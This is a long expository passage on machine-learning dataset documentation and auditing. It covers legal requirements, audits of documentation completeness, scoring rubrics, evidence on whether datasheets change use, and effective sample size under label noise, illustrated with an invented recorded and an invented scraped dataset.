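### What the recorded set's documents already cover

The table shows what the two imagined companies could take from the recorded set's datasheet and Croissant file, and what they would have to add. Article 10 applies to the glove and AB 2013 to the video generator. Article 53 also applies to the generator if it counts as a general-purpose model.

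| Legal item | Already in the recorded set's documents | What the company adds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10: origin and original purpose | Yes. The datasheet describes the recruitment and reproduces the consent form. | A check that its own use fits the consent |
| Article 10: labelling and cleaning | Yes, in the datasheet and the RAI fields | Anything it does to the data afterwards |
| Article 10: quantity and suitability | Partly. Both documents give 2,000 clips of 40 people. | Evidence that this is enough for the glove's users |
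| Article 10: biases | Partly. Both give the volunteers' ages and handedness. | The likely effects on patients, and measures against them |
| AB 2013: sources, types of data, collection dates, processing, personal information | Yes, mostly in the datasheet | A short summary |
| AB 2013: protected works and licensing | Partly. Both name the licence. | Whether it bought or licensed the data |
| AB 2013: consumer information | No specific question or field | The answer "no" |
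| AB 2013: purpose in the system and date of first use | No | Both |
| Article 53: amount of training data | Partly. The datasheet gives the length of the recordings. | The total for all its video data |
| Article 53: copyright refusals and illegal content | No | What it did about both |

The documents contain most of the data's history but little about the product, because the team can't know what a company will build. A company using the scraped set would have to reconstruct the history too. It could count the clips and inspect the labels, but it might never learn why the data was originally collected.

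### Size and quality in the rules

None of these rules sets a minimum number of examples. NeurIPS's 4-gigabyte limit only determines when authors must provide a sample, and the EU's 3% threshold only determines which datasets a provider has to name.

AB 2013 requires developers to give the number of data points, but a general range is enough. The recorded set contains 2,000 clips, or 18.72 million data points if a developer counts every video frame and sensor reading separately.

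The rules don't set a numerical threshold for quality either, such as a maximum rate of wrong labels or a minimum kappa. NeurIPS does expect evidence that a dataset is useful. A paper presenting a training dataset must show that the dataset improves results on a stated task, and a paper that offers only the "potential" for improvement is outside the track's scope. The recorded set's team could do this by training one program with its clips and one without, then testing both on people from another laboratory.

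Article 10 comes closest to a legal standard of data quality, and its requirements depend on the system's purpose. If the glove is for stroke patients over 60, data from 40 healthy people aged 19 to 34 are unlikely to be "sufficiently representative". Recording another 400 students would not change that, but recording 40 patients might. The scraped set may already contain many older people's hands, but anyone using it for this glove would have to find and check them first.

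## Auditing and scoring a published dataset

The company that makes the glove, a NeurIPS reviewer and a student who finds the scraped set through a search engine all have to decide whether to trust data that other people collected. Each needs to audit the dataset, which means checking its documents against a list of questions and then against the data.

### How to audit someone else's dataset

The auditor first gathers the paper, the datasheet, the repository page, the Croissant file, the licence, the consent form, any code and the list of changes. They also write down the version number, because a later release may differ.

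An auditor should check more than one document, because copies of the same information can differ. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins and found that, on widely used hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50%. An auditor should therefore look for the licence in the creators' own release and check the licences of any older datasets that the new one contains.

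Next, the auditor goes through a fixed list of questions and marks each answer as present, absent or not applicable, with a note of where it appears. A second person can then check the marks.

The auditor then judges whether each answer has any substance. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) turns 143 concerns about ethics and trustworthiness into questions about a dataset's documents, and separates a plain "yes" from a "yes" with evidence or justification. A datasheet that states that consent was voluntary gets a plain "yes", and one that also reproduces the message the volunteers received gets a "yes" with evidence. Even the higher mark applies only to the document, so someone still has to read the message and decide whether the volunteers were free to refuse.

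The fourth step is to check the data itself. The auditor should draw examples at random, because the first 200 files may all come from the same four people. Checking the labels of 200 clips takes about 33 minutes at ten seconds a clip. If 66 of the 200 labels are wrong, the error rate for the whole set is probably between 27% and 40%. If none are wrong, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%. A sample of 200 gives almost the same precision for the scraped set's 100,000 clips as for the recorded set's 2,000.

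Random samples are poor at revealing duplicates, however. If every clip in the scraped set appeared exactly twice, half the set would be redundant, yet a random sample of 200 would have only about an 18% chance of containing both copies of even one clip. The auditor therefore needs a program that compares all the files. Checksums catch exact copies, but finding recompressed videos takes software that compares the images.

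In the last step, the auditor compares the documents' claims with the data and records which claims nobody can check:

| Claim or question | Check | What the auditor can record |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded set: 50 clips from each of 40 people | Count the files for each volunteer's code | Confirmed or contradicted |
| Recorded set: the annotators agreed on 1,700 clips | Count the matches in the table of individual labels | Confirmed or contradicted |
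| Recorded set: the largest clock offset was 38 ms | Find the middle clap in some of the full recordings | Confirmed for those sessions only |
| Recorded set: the annotators worked separately | None | Unknown, resting on the team's word |
| Scraped set: 100,000 clips | Count the files, then search for copies | The number of different clips |
| Scraped set: a program chose the labels | Label a random sample by hand | The error rate, but not which program it was |
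| Scraped set: how the collector chose these clips from 10 million | None | Unknown |

Some contradictions are visible without special knowledge of the subject. A few minutes in a spreadsheet is enough to find that the hospital dataset's "age over 70" column conflicts with the patients' exact ages, or that a set of "different" stroke patients includes Sylvester Stallone.

The unknowns belong in the audit's result. An auditor who leaves them out gives the impression that somebody checked everything.

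### What auditors have found

Most published audits cover only the second and third steps, because reading documents is much quicker than opening data. In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) assessed 60 datasets published in the conference's dataset track between 2021 and 2023. Their rubric has 18 items in five groups: scope, ethics and reflection, data handling, data quality, and the FAIR principles. For each item, reviewers decide whether the documents meet a minimum standard. If so, reviewers also rate the documents against a standard of excellence as "full", "partial" or "none".

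The first 30 datasets served mainly to train the reviewers and improve the rubric. The main results come from the other 30, ten for each year, with two reviewers per dataset. By then a review took about an hour on average. The reviewers agreed closely, with a median coefficient of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But they discussed their disagreements and could change their marks, so the figure may overstate how well reviewers working independently would agree.

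The best-documented dataset met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst 39%. Every dataset passed on three items: its purpose, its suitability for that purpose, and its reliability, which here means a description of what the data represent. About 93% passed on collection, processing and annotation. Excellence was much rarer, and only one of the 18 items earned "full" marks more than half the time. The makers of one type of dataset, for example, passed on reliability by describing the videos their screen captures came from, but outsiders could not verify the description because they had no access to the videos.

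All 30 datasets failed two of the items. One requires a measurement of the environmental impact of making the dataset, and the other requires a statement about how the makers' own background may have influenced their choices. Many researchers would not expect either from a set of weather readings, for example. Failing both items limited every dataset to a score of at most 89%, and the best one lost almost no points on the other items. The percentages therefore depend partly on what Bhardwaj and colleagues think a dataset's makers should tell its users.

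Datasets on public repositories have much less documentation. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* examined 25 popular datasets from each of Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the University of California, Irvine repository. It checked each dataset's web page for 39 pieces of information, mostly drawn from the datasheet questions. Very few pages had more than half of them. The study first appeared in 2023, before Croissant existed, so the pages may have changed since.

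The number of examples was one of the easiest facts to find and appeared on 90 of the 100 pages. Only 39 pages described how anyone had sampled, cleaned or labelled the data. Two pages warned against particular uses, one mentioned an ethical review, and none had a list of corrections. Of the 38 datasets about people, two had information about consent. Someone comparing datasets by their web pages can therefore nearly always compare size, but only sometimes the sampling, cleaning and labelling that determine quality.

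*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) covers many more datasets but in less depth. It is based on 7,433 dataset cards, the descriptions on datasets' Hugging Face pages. The site recommends five sections, including one on how the dataset was created and one on considerations for using it. Software compared the cards' headings with the 27 titles that Hugging Face suggests, and 84% matched exactly. This is good evidence that people keep the template's headings, but the section under a matching heading can be empty.

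Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, studied 4,041 papers that describe datasets from across the sciences. The papers appeared in two journals, *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, between 2015 and June 2023. A system built around a language model searched each paper for the information that machine-learning researchers ask for. The team then did the same for 232 dataset papers from NeurIPS. Nearly all the journal papers described how people had collected the data (97%) and what others could use them for (97%). Other items were much rarer:

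| Information in the paper | Science journals | NeurIPS, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits, and uses to avoid | 8% | 65% |
| Bias, privacy or sensitivity, for data about people | 12% | 58% |
| Plans for maintenance | 0.4% | 54% |
| How the makers checked the labels | 30% | 61% |
| Who labelled the data | 4% | 2% |
| Who collected the data | 4% | 3% |

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues also give a second figure for label checks in the journals, 46%. This is probably a mistake, because the figures for the two journals are 39% and 10%, and an average can't be higher than both.

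These percentages are inflated, because the system counted any mention of a topic, however brief. It also made some errors, such as mistaking a description of the people in the data for a description of the people who collected it. But the differences between the journals and NeurIPS are too large to result from the method.

Hutiri and colleagues applied TEDI to 114 datasets that contain human voices. They gave a dataset credit for a whole category if its documents answered any one of its questions, rather than answering all 143 questions for each dataset. A single remark could therefore earn credit for all of consent, which has nine questions. Even under this lenient rule, licensing and ownership was the only ethical category that more than half the datasets covered. Documents for scraped datasets almost never mentioned consent or privacy. Datasets from volunteers and paid online workers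 did better, and just over half of those mentioned pay.

In this sample, researchers had recorded most datasets of up to 10 hours themselves, while most datasets above 1,000 hours came from scraping. The recorded set, with 40 hours, falls between these sizes, where collection methods varied widely. Common Voice is an important exception among the large datasets, with more than 30,000 hours of speech from volunteers.

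### What is most often missing, and whether it is improving

Across these audits, the most neglected topic is the people who annotated or collected the data. Fewer than one paper in twenty describes the annotators or the collectors, both in the journals and at NeurIPS. Documentation also almost never lists corrections, explains how old versions are handled or reports environmental impact. Ordinary web pages and papers in science journals almost never state which uses to avoid.

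Dataset makers mostly supply the information they are asked for. The NeurIPS track recommended templates such as datasheets, and 91% of the 232 papers came with such a document. The two journals asked authors for intended uses and sources, and almost every paper included them. The fields on a repository's pages have the same effect. All 50 datasets from OpenML and Irvine had a licence or terms of use, but only 12 of the 25 from Hugging Face did. Information about annotators is an exception, since data statements and datasheets both include questions about the people who annotated the data, but few authors answer them.

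The evidence on whether documentation is improving is mixed. In the NeurIPS sample of Bhardwaj and colleagues, the median dataset met 78% of the minimum standards in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023, although the conference had added requirements each year. The share with a structured document such as a datasheet fell from 80% to 50%. Ten datasets a year are too few to establish a decline, but the sample shows no sign of progress. The 91% that Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found for the same years suggests that the two teams counted different things.

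In the journals, the share of papers that stated limits on use rose from 3% in 2016 to 12% in 2022, and the share that described the annotators rose from 1.5% in 2015 to 9.8% in 2023. Checks on the labels did not become more common.

Machine-readable metadata have improved most clearly. *Croissant Baker* looked for Croissant files for the 497 papers that the NeurIPS track accepted in 2025, the first year the file was compulsory, and found one for 426 (86%). Of the other 71 papers, 69 had no public web address for a dataset. Only two of the 425 papers with an address lacked a file. But few submissions that year included the optional responsible-AI fields (NeurIPS, 2025), so the gain was mostly in structure rather than in information on bias, limits and labelling.

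### Schemes for scoring

The audits above measure documentation. Winata and colleagues object that this is not the same as measuring quality, because datasheet questions are open-ended and come with no criteria for a good answer. Their alternative, DataRubrics, covers ten dimensions:

- where the data came from, and whether people or programs made them
- who or what labelled them
- how new they are, as opposed to translated or derived from other data
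- how fully the paper describes their creation
- what part they play in training or testing
- the instructions for annotators
- the checks on quality
- the human languages in the data
- other kinds of language, such as notation for molecules
- whether the code is public

DataRubrics gives a dataset labels instead of one number, and a dataset can have several labels on the same dimension. For example, if people wrote half the examples and a language model wrote the rest, both labels apply. The grader must give a reason for each label and point to the passage that supports it.

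Winata and colleagues tested the scheme on 100 papers, both accepted and rejected, submitted to the NeurIPS track from 2022 to 2024. A specialist graded each paper and a second one checked the result. When the researchers rechecked the annotations with the help of answers from a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, they concluded that 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors came from mixing up human-written and model-generated labels. They also concluded that a model could help human reviewers notice details.

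The conclusion is plausible, but the test is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The people who decided which annotations were wrong had seen the model's answers, which can sway a judge. The model also made similar mistakes about who had written the labels. The test gives better evidence that careful human graders make many errors than that a model would make fewer.

DataRubrics sets clearer criteria than a datasheet does, but it also depends on the paper alone. Its instructions require the language model to judge strictly by the paper's content and not to speculate, so a paper with a convincing account of quality checks will get a good label even if the checks failed.

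Metric Hub, the library of 60 measures for medical data, evaluates the data directly. Becker and colleagues argue that people too often judge data by how well a program trained on them performs. That performance also depends on the program's design and settings, and it may fall when the data become more realistic, for example because they now include rare cases that are harder to recognise.

Users of Metric Hub first decide which aspects of quality matter for their purpose and its risks. A decision tree for each of 14 measurable aspects then leads them to suitable measures. The tree for accuracy starts by asking whether there is a true value to compare against, such as a repeated measurement or a reading from a better instrument. If so, the user can calculate how far the two readings differ. Otherwise, the tree leads to entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a signal is, which gives only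 a rough idea of the noise. Becker and colleagues urge users to record why they chose each measure.

For the glove, a company might first check how well the data represent patients and how noisy the labels are. The recorded set has a table of individual labels, so the company can measure disagreement between annotators directly. The scraped set has only one label per clip, so the company would have to pay people to label a sample before it could do the same.

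The schemes treat size very differently:

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Result | Treatment of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 39-item test sheet | The dataset's web page | A percentage | One point for giving the number, whatever it is |
| The 18-item NeurIPS rubric | The paper and its documents | Passes, and marks for excellence | No item of its own |
| TEDI | All the documents | An answer to each question | Recorded separately, as the number and length of recordings |
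| DataRubrics | The paper | Labels with reasons | Not one of the ten dimensions |
| Metric Hub | The data | A set of measurements | One of 14 aspects of quality |

Metric Hub is the only one of the five that treats the amount of data as an aspect of quality. It groups size with class balance, level of detail and variety under representativeness. This seems right, because the number of examples is useful mainly as a sign of how much of the world the data cover.

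### Scoring the recorded and the scraped set

The 39-item test sheet is the easiest scheme to apply to both invented datasets because each item needs only a yes or no. The score is the share of applicable items that the documents cover.

Suppose the recorded set's datasheet answers all the datasheet questions, while the scraped set's page gives only the collector's name and email address, the number of clips, the two labels, a note that a program assigned the labels, and a sentence on the intended use.

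| Group of items | Items | Recorded set | Scraped set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Composition | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Collection | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Processing and labelling | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Uses | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 39 | 33 (85%) | 8 (21%) |

The recorded set loses three points under composition because it lacks statistical extras, such as plots that compare pairs of variables. None of the 100 popular datasets had these either. The recorded set loses the other three because the team did not formally analyze the dataset's effects on the volunteers, describe alternative ways to process the data, or list the papers that use the set.

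The scraped set gets a point under "processing and labelling" for stating only that a program chose the labels. A stricter auditor would withhold the point, and the score would fall to 18%. Averaging the six groups instead of the 39 items would raise the score to 27%, because the short motivation group would count as much as the long one on composition. Small differences between two datasets' scores therefore mean little, but no reasonable scoring choice would close a gap of more than 60 points.

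### What an average hides

If the recorded set's team forgot the licence, the set's score would fall from 33 to 32, or from 85% to 82%, the same drop as for a missing plot. The dataset would still look excellent beside the popular ones on public repositories, but the company could not safely use any of its clips.

Even with its licence in place, the recorded dataset doesn't include the patients this company needs. The team says so in the datasheet and earns two points on the test sheet, one for describing limits and one for naming uses to avoid. Describing more fully why the data don't suit the glove therefore raises the score.

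A well-written datasheet can also earn a dataset a high score. If a language model invented a complete datasheet for the scraped set, a yes/no test sheet would give that set about as many points as the recorded set, no matter how many of the scraped set's labels were wrong.

Yes/no scoring gives the writer a reason to bluff. "We checked all labels carefully" earns the point because it provides information about errors, while "Unknown" earns nothing, although it is more useful to a reader than a false assurance. Hutiri and colleagues' separate mark for evidence reduces this problem, because a bluffer would have to invent the evidence too. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that makers who work through a list of items may tick boxes instead of thinking.

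A safer method begins with the questions that can rule a dataset out for a particular use, and the auditor answers these from the data and the original documents:

- Do the licence and the consent form allow this use?
- Can the auditor open the files, and do they match their description?
- Is there a credible account of where the data came from?
- Do the data include the kind of people or situations that the product will meet?
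- Is the error rate in a random sample low enough for the purpose?

One "no" is enough reason to reject the dataset or return to its makers. An "unknown" on a question that matters has the same effect until someone finds the answer. For a commercial glove for stroke patients, the recorded set would fail the first and fourth questions, despite its 85%. For a university study of how healthy young adults pick up a cup, it would pass them all, provided the sample of labels proved accurate. The scraped set would fail for either use because it has no licence. A score is useful only for comparing the datasets that remain after these questions.

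## Whether documentation changes how datasets are used

Audits can't show whether documentation affects the people who use a dataset, because auditors examine the documents and not the readers. Boyd tested this in a doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), by giving a datasheet to only some of the people who worked with the same data. The dissertation's main experiment appeared as an article in 2021.

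### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Boyd recruited 23 people who work with machine learning, including eight students. Their experience ranged from a few weeks to 15 years. Each received 171 photographs of faces and a description of a job for a chain of jewellery shops, which wanted a program to detect customers' faces, recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Boyd deliberately picked an unbalanced set of photographs, in which 89% showed people who appeared to be white and 71% showed men.

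Boyd randomly chose 11 of the participants to receive a datasheet as well. It stated that the source of the photographs was heavily white and male, and that the people in them might not have agreed to publication. All the participants spent about 25 minutes planning how to use the data while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them and asked about ethics only at the end.

| When the participant first mentioned an ethical problem | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
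|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question on ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question on ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Ten of the 11 participants read at least part of the datasheet, and four of them first mentioned a problem while reading it. Some of the four were reading a purely technical passage at the time. One engineer, for example, thought of racial bias while reading how the photographs were sampled. The only person who never mentioned a problem was the one who did not read the datasheet.

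The result favours datasheets, but the groups were small. If the datasheet had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. Everyone without a datasheet named a problem during the interview, so they knew about such problems. As Boyd suggests, they may have thought these problems were irrelevant to the task until someone raised them.

Noticing a problem also doesn't necessarily change how people use the data. Four participants, all with a datasheet, considered looking for another dataset, though one person without a datasheet considered stopping the project. Nobody built anything, so the study can't show whether they would have followed through.

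The study also tested the datasheet under unusually favourable conditions. Boyd wrote it for a dataset with known flaws, and the participants had little else to read. Boyd also labelled the participants' remarks while watching recordings of their screens, and so knew who had a datasheet.

### What practitioners write and read

Datasheets written in an ordinary workplace may be much less useful than Boyd's. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, interviewed 14 people at one large technology company twice each, and between the interviews asked them to answer the datasheet questions for a dataset they had recently worked with.

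Only one of the 11 datasheets that the researchers analysed had consistently detailed answers. Most participants answered the first part of a question and ignored the request to explain. Five answered some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for. When participants didn't know an answer, they usually left it blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one checked an answer with a colleague.

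The researchers did not intend this as a test of datasheets, and they left out the advice on when to answer each question. But the results limit what one can conclude from Boyd's experiment, because an engineer can't use a datasheet to spot a problem it doesn't describe.

One team in the interviews had trained a model on a dataset with no record of its origin, and a member called the data "useless just because there was no documentation on it". The team then began recording where its data came from. But another participant complained that most colleagues glance at the documentation and then arrange a meeting to ask questions. Participants mainly wanted to know whether company rules allowed them to use a dataset, and gave less thought to whether it was suitable.

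### Complete pages and downloads

On Hugging Face, documentation and popularity are closely linked. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* covers the 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a dataset card with any text, but these drew 95.0% of all downloads. Among datasets with cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had all five recommended sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

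A few very popular datasets dominate these figures, since 82 drew 80% of the downloads. Even among the other datasets, those with cards must have drawn at least three quarters of the remaining downloads.

Popularity can also cause documentation. If 500 people use a dataset, many will email the same questions, and the team will save time by answering them on the dataset's page. Heger's interviews support this explanation. One participant would write documentation only if it was worth the effort, for instance because other people would use the data, and another valued it for preventing interruptions.

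A third factor can cause both better documentation and wider use. A famous laboratory attracts more users and has more staff to write dataset cards, and a dataset with a published paper comes with text that its makers can copy into the card.

The researchers tried to isolate the effect of the usage section by training a language model to predict downloads from the text of the cards. When they deleted that section, predicted downloads fell by 1.85%. The drop reflects what the model learned from existing cards, where the same confounding factors are present, so it doesn't show how users would respond if a team removed the section.

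Pages about AI models show a similar pattern. *Learning From the Best* (2026) covers 66,909 models on Hugging Face, and documentation length was among the best predictors of downloads and likes, though this is also only a correlation.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, came closer to an experiment by changing the model pages. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had no card or only a very short one. The researchers compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

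| Cards added in the week of | Models | Change in downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2022 | 26 | +2.2% (similar models: +2.4%) |
| 14 November 2022 | 16 | +29.0% (no significant change for similar models) |

The Thanksgiving holiday, which the researchers suggest may have hidden an effect in the first batch, doesn't explain why only the second batch gained. It fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both dates, and would also have affected the comparison models. With 16 models, a sudden rise in interest in one or two of them could account for much of the 29% gain. The experiment is weak evidence that better pages increase downloads, and it did not include datasets.

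### Shared data and citations

Researchers have studied for longer whether scientific papers that share their data receive more citations. *Sharing Detailed Research Data Is Associated with Increased Citation Rate* (Piwowar, Day and Fridsma, 2007) examined 85 publications on cancer trials and found that public data was associated with 69% more citations. A later study by Piwowar and Vision controlled for more differences between papers and found only 9% more. According to *The academic impact of Open Science*, a 2025 review, only 6% of the citations in that later study came from people reusing the data.

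*The citation advantage of linking publications to research data* (Colavizza, Hrynaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2020) analysed 531,889 articles. According to *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints*, the articles with data in a repository had about 25% more citations than those whose authors shared data on request or in files attached to the article. This may simply be because authors who use repositories are more careful or better funded.

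Christensen, Dafoe and colleagues (2019), in *A study of the impact of data sharing on article citations*, reduced this problem by using changes in journals' rules. Papers that a journal published just before it began to require public data should resemble those it published just afterwards. The researchers matched 17 such journals with 13 that had not changed their rules and found no significant difference in citations. In two leading economics and political science journals that enforced their rules more strictly, papers that shared their data gained an estimated 97 citations. Sharing may therefore help when authors actually do it, but results from two leading journals may not apply elsewhere.

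These studies measure the effect of sharing data, not of documenting them, and a spreadsheet with unexplained columns can count as shared data. The citations also usually go to a paper rather than to the dataset. According to *Geospatial Metadata Improves Discoverability by Connecting Datasets Across Scientific Disciplines* (2026), only 0.4% of the 3.9 million citations linked to 102,650 datasets in Harvard Dataverse cite a dataset directly.

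Direct evidence of reuse is scarce. *How are research data referenced?* (2025) reports a search of three sources for references to datasets in the German repository RADAR. People outside the original team had referenced only 21 datasets, or 1.3%.

The effect of documentation is hard to detect with numbers this small. Suppose half of the repository's datasets were well documented, and this doubled their chance of reuse. Then about 14 of the 21 reused datasets would be expected to be well documented. But even if documentation had no effect, 14 or more would be well documented by chance about 9% of the time.

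*Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) presents software that finds mentions of datasets in ordinary text, which could reveal reuse that citation databases miss. It leaves questions for future research, including whether better-documented datasets are mentioned more often.

### What NeurIPS authors and reviewers thought

After making Croissant files compulsory in 2025, NeurIPS surveyed authors and reviewers about the new rules. The replies were mostly favourable:

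| Opinion | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The new requirements made reviews fairer or more thorough | 851 authors | 58% |
| The requirements had little effect on reviews | 851 authors | 15% |
| Review quality still needed improvement | 851 authors | 25% |
| The hosting and metadata rules were effective in raising standards | 851 authors | 63% |
| The automated metadata reports were useful | 155 reviewers | 69% |
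| The compliance checklist made assessment more efficient | 155 reviewers | 70% |

The replies are good evidence that many people found the rules useful, and they helped NeurIPS identify problems, for instance that several reviewers wanted shorter reports. But the percentages may not apply to all reviewers, because people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. About 107 of the track's 2,680 reviewers called the reports useful. The true share would be 4% if every reviewer who didn't reply thought the reports useless and 98% if they all thought them useful, though neither extreme is likely.

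NeurIPS sent the survey after announcing its decisions, and authors whose papers were accepted may be more likely to call the reviews fair. The survey results don't show how many of the 851 had papers accepted. NeurIPS had also changed other submission rules that year, so authors could not easily separate the effects of the different changes.

The main problem is that reviewers can find a report useful without judging a paper any differently, and more replies would not solve it. NeurIPS could test for an effect on their judgments by showing the reports to a random half of reviewers and comparing how many faults each half finds in the datasets.

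### Do AI agents benefit from structured metadata?

AI agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks with tools such as search engines. They can read ordinary web pages, so they may not need metadata in a fixed format.

In *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?*, Chen, Alrashed and colleagues (2026) at Google compared two agents on 58 short searches, such as "air quality baltimore". Both agents used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. One searched the open web, and the other searched 90 million structured dataset descriptions that websites had published, mostly with schema.org, the vocabulary that Croissant extends. Each could return up to three results per search.

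| | Structured descriptions | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Searches answered, of 58 | 40 | 56 |
| Results returned | 112 | 164 |
| Highly relevant results | 68 (61%) | 99 (60%) |
| Pages with data in a machine-readable form | About 80 (71%) | About 80 (49%) |
| Results that met all three criteria | 52 (46%) | 46 (28%) |

A result met all three criteria if it was highly relevant, offered machine-readable data and was a dataset page with its own metadata. The agent with structured descriptions had a higher success rate, mainly because it returned fewer unusable pages. The two agents found about the same number of pages with machine-readable data in total. The agent on the open web answered 16 more searches, partly because many websites don't publish structured descriptions.

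The third criterion favours the agent with structured descriptions, because that agent searched only pages with metadata. The agents also used different search engines, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the metadata from the effect of the ranking. Google runs both engines, and its Gemini model judged most of the results, although people checked a sample and rated the 31% of pages that the software could not process.

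Chen and colleagues recommend that agents search structured descriptions first and turn to the open web if they find nothing. This is sensible, since news articles and charts are wasted effort for an agent that has to download data automatically.

However, the experiment covers only finding data. To test whether Croissant changes how data are used, researchers could give agents the same files with and without the description, and compare how often they load the right column or respect the licence. With the recorded set, they could check whether the agent keeps each volunteer's clips together when it splits the data for training and testing.

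### What documentation costs, and who pays

Most of Heger's participants took between 30 minutes and three hours to answer the questions. The participant who wrote the one detailed datasheet spent five to six hours, but only one or two of those on the answers and the rest on noting where the company already kept the information, which the researchers had also requested. Detailed documentation can take much longer. The Healthsheet for diabetes data took two months of work. The model cards in the download experiment took 40 minutes each.

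In the NeurIPS survey, 16% of authors reported difficulty hosting their datasets, often because the datasets were a terabyte or larger or because a platform limited uploads. Automatic generation of Croissant metadata also sometimes failed for complex datasets.

A dataset's makers do most of the work of documenting it, while many of the benefits go to people outside the team. Suppose the recorded set's team spends 20 hours on its datasheet and Croissant file, and these save each outside user two hours of guesswork and emails. Ten users would then save as much time as the team spent, but if the set is like most of those in RADAR, it may never have an outside user. The team can't know in advance how many it will have.

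Dataset makers also benefit, because documentation can replace emails and preserve knowledge when someone leaves. One of Heger's participants had to learn as much as possible about a project from a colleague who was about to retire. But an employee with a product to finish may not consider these benefits. One participant said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

The job of writing a datasheet can also fall to someone who doesn't know all the answers. At the company, engineers who collected data struggled with questions about labelling, and data scientists who received the data later could not describe how it was collected. In the laboratory that made the recordings, a doctoral student who joins after they are finished could easily end up writing the whole datasheet. The answers would be better if the people who recruited the volunteers, ran the sensors and labelled the clips each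 answered the questions about their own work.

Automation reduces the work of documentation unevenly, because a person still has to supply entries such as the description, licence and creator. *Croissant Baker* proposes that an AI agent could suggest these entries from public documents for a person to approve, while the data stay on the owner's computer.

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets will always take time and that organisations will need to change their incentives to allow for it. NeurIPS has changed the incentives for authors by making a Croissant file a condition of acceptance. Most of Heger's participants worked on datasets that would never be released outside the company, so a conference's rules would give them no reason to write more documentation.

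## Deciding whether a smaller dataset is worth more than a larger one

A team that writes a datasheet, checks its clocks and pays a second annotator could instead spend that time and money collecting more examples. Which is better depends on how much each example is worth, which a user can estimate.

### Who makes the claim

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) argue in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* that trying to make up for poor data with more data is "a mathematically provable losing proposition". The mathematics comes from *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) by Meng, a Harvard statistician who also worked on the vaccination study.

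Winata and colleagues give reviewers a more cautious warning. They think reviewers are tempted to judge a dataset by its size because size is easy to see, even for a reviewer who doesn't speak the dataset's language.

Like the SOPHIAS team, Liang and colleagues justify a small dataset by its quality. They present PULSE, which has 9.6 hours of recordings from 40 volunteers, as closely aligned and densely labelled rather than large. CAPTURE-24, another dataset in their comparison, has 2,562 hours from 151 people, but only from motion sensors.

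A user can compare a smaller dataset with a larger one by effective sample size, which is the number of independent, randomly drawn, correctly labelled examples that would be as informative as the dataset. Label errors, multiple examples from the same person and biased selection all lower it, and the user can calculate each reduction separately.

### The cost of random label errors

Suppose a share e of the labels in a two-class dataset are flipped at random, and a program gives the wrong answer for a share R of the clips. The program disagrees with a label either when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong. Together these cases make up

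R(1 − e) + e(1 − R) = e + R(1 − 2e)

of the clips. With 40% of labels flipped, a perfect program disagrees with 40% of them, and a program that errs on 10% of clips disagrees with 42%. The better program still comes out ahead, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 2.

Random variation falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so it takes 25 times as many to detect a gap one fifth as large. In general, n examples with random label errors are worth about

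n(1 − 2e)²

correctly labelled ones. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains both steps, which go back to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. The same factor appears in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) for something as simple as a majority vote.

| Labels wrong | Worth of the recorded set's 2,000 clips | Worth of the scraped set's 100,000 clips |
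|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 1,620 | 81,000 |
| 20% | 720 | 36,000 |
| 40% | 80 | 4,000 |
| 44% | 29 | 1,440 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

If 5% of the recorded set's labels are wrong, the scraped set becomes worth less only when its error rate reaches nearly 44%. Tossing a coin for each label would give 50%, so random errors alone will rarely outweigh a fifty-fold advantage in size. In the audit example, the scraped set would be worth 21,000 clips at a 27% error rate and 4,000 at 40%, both more than the recorded set.

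These figures are approximate because they come from worst-case guarantees, and in practice a program may need fewer examples. More importantly, they hold only if the errors are unrelated to what a clip shows. If the program that labelled the scraped set called every hand resting on a cup "gripping", a million more clips labelled the same way would only reinforce the mistake. Clock drift that shifts every volunteer's readings the same way doesn't average out either.

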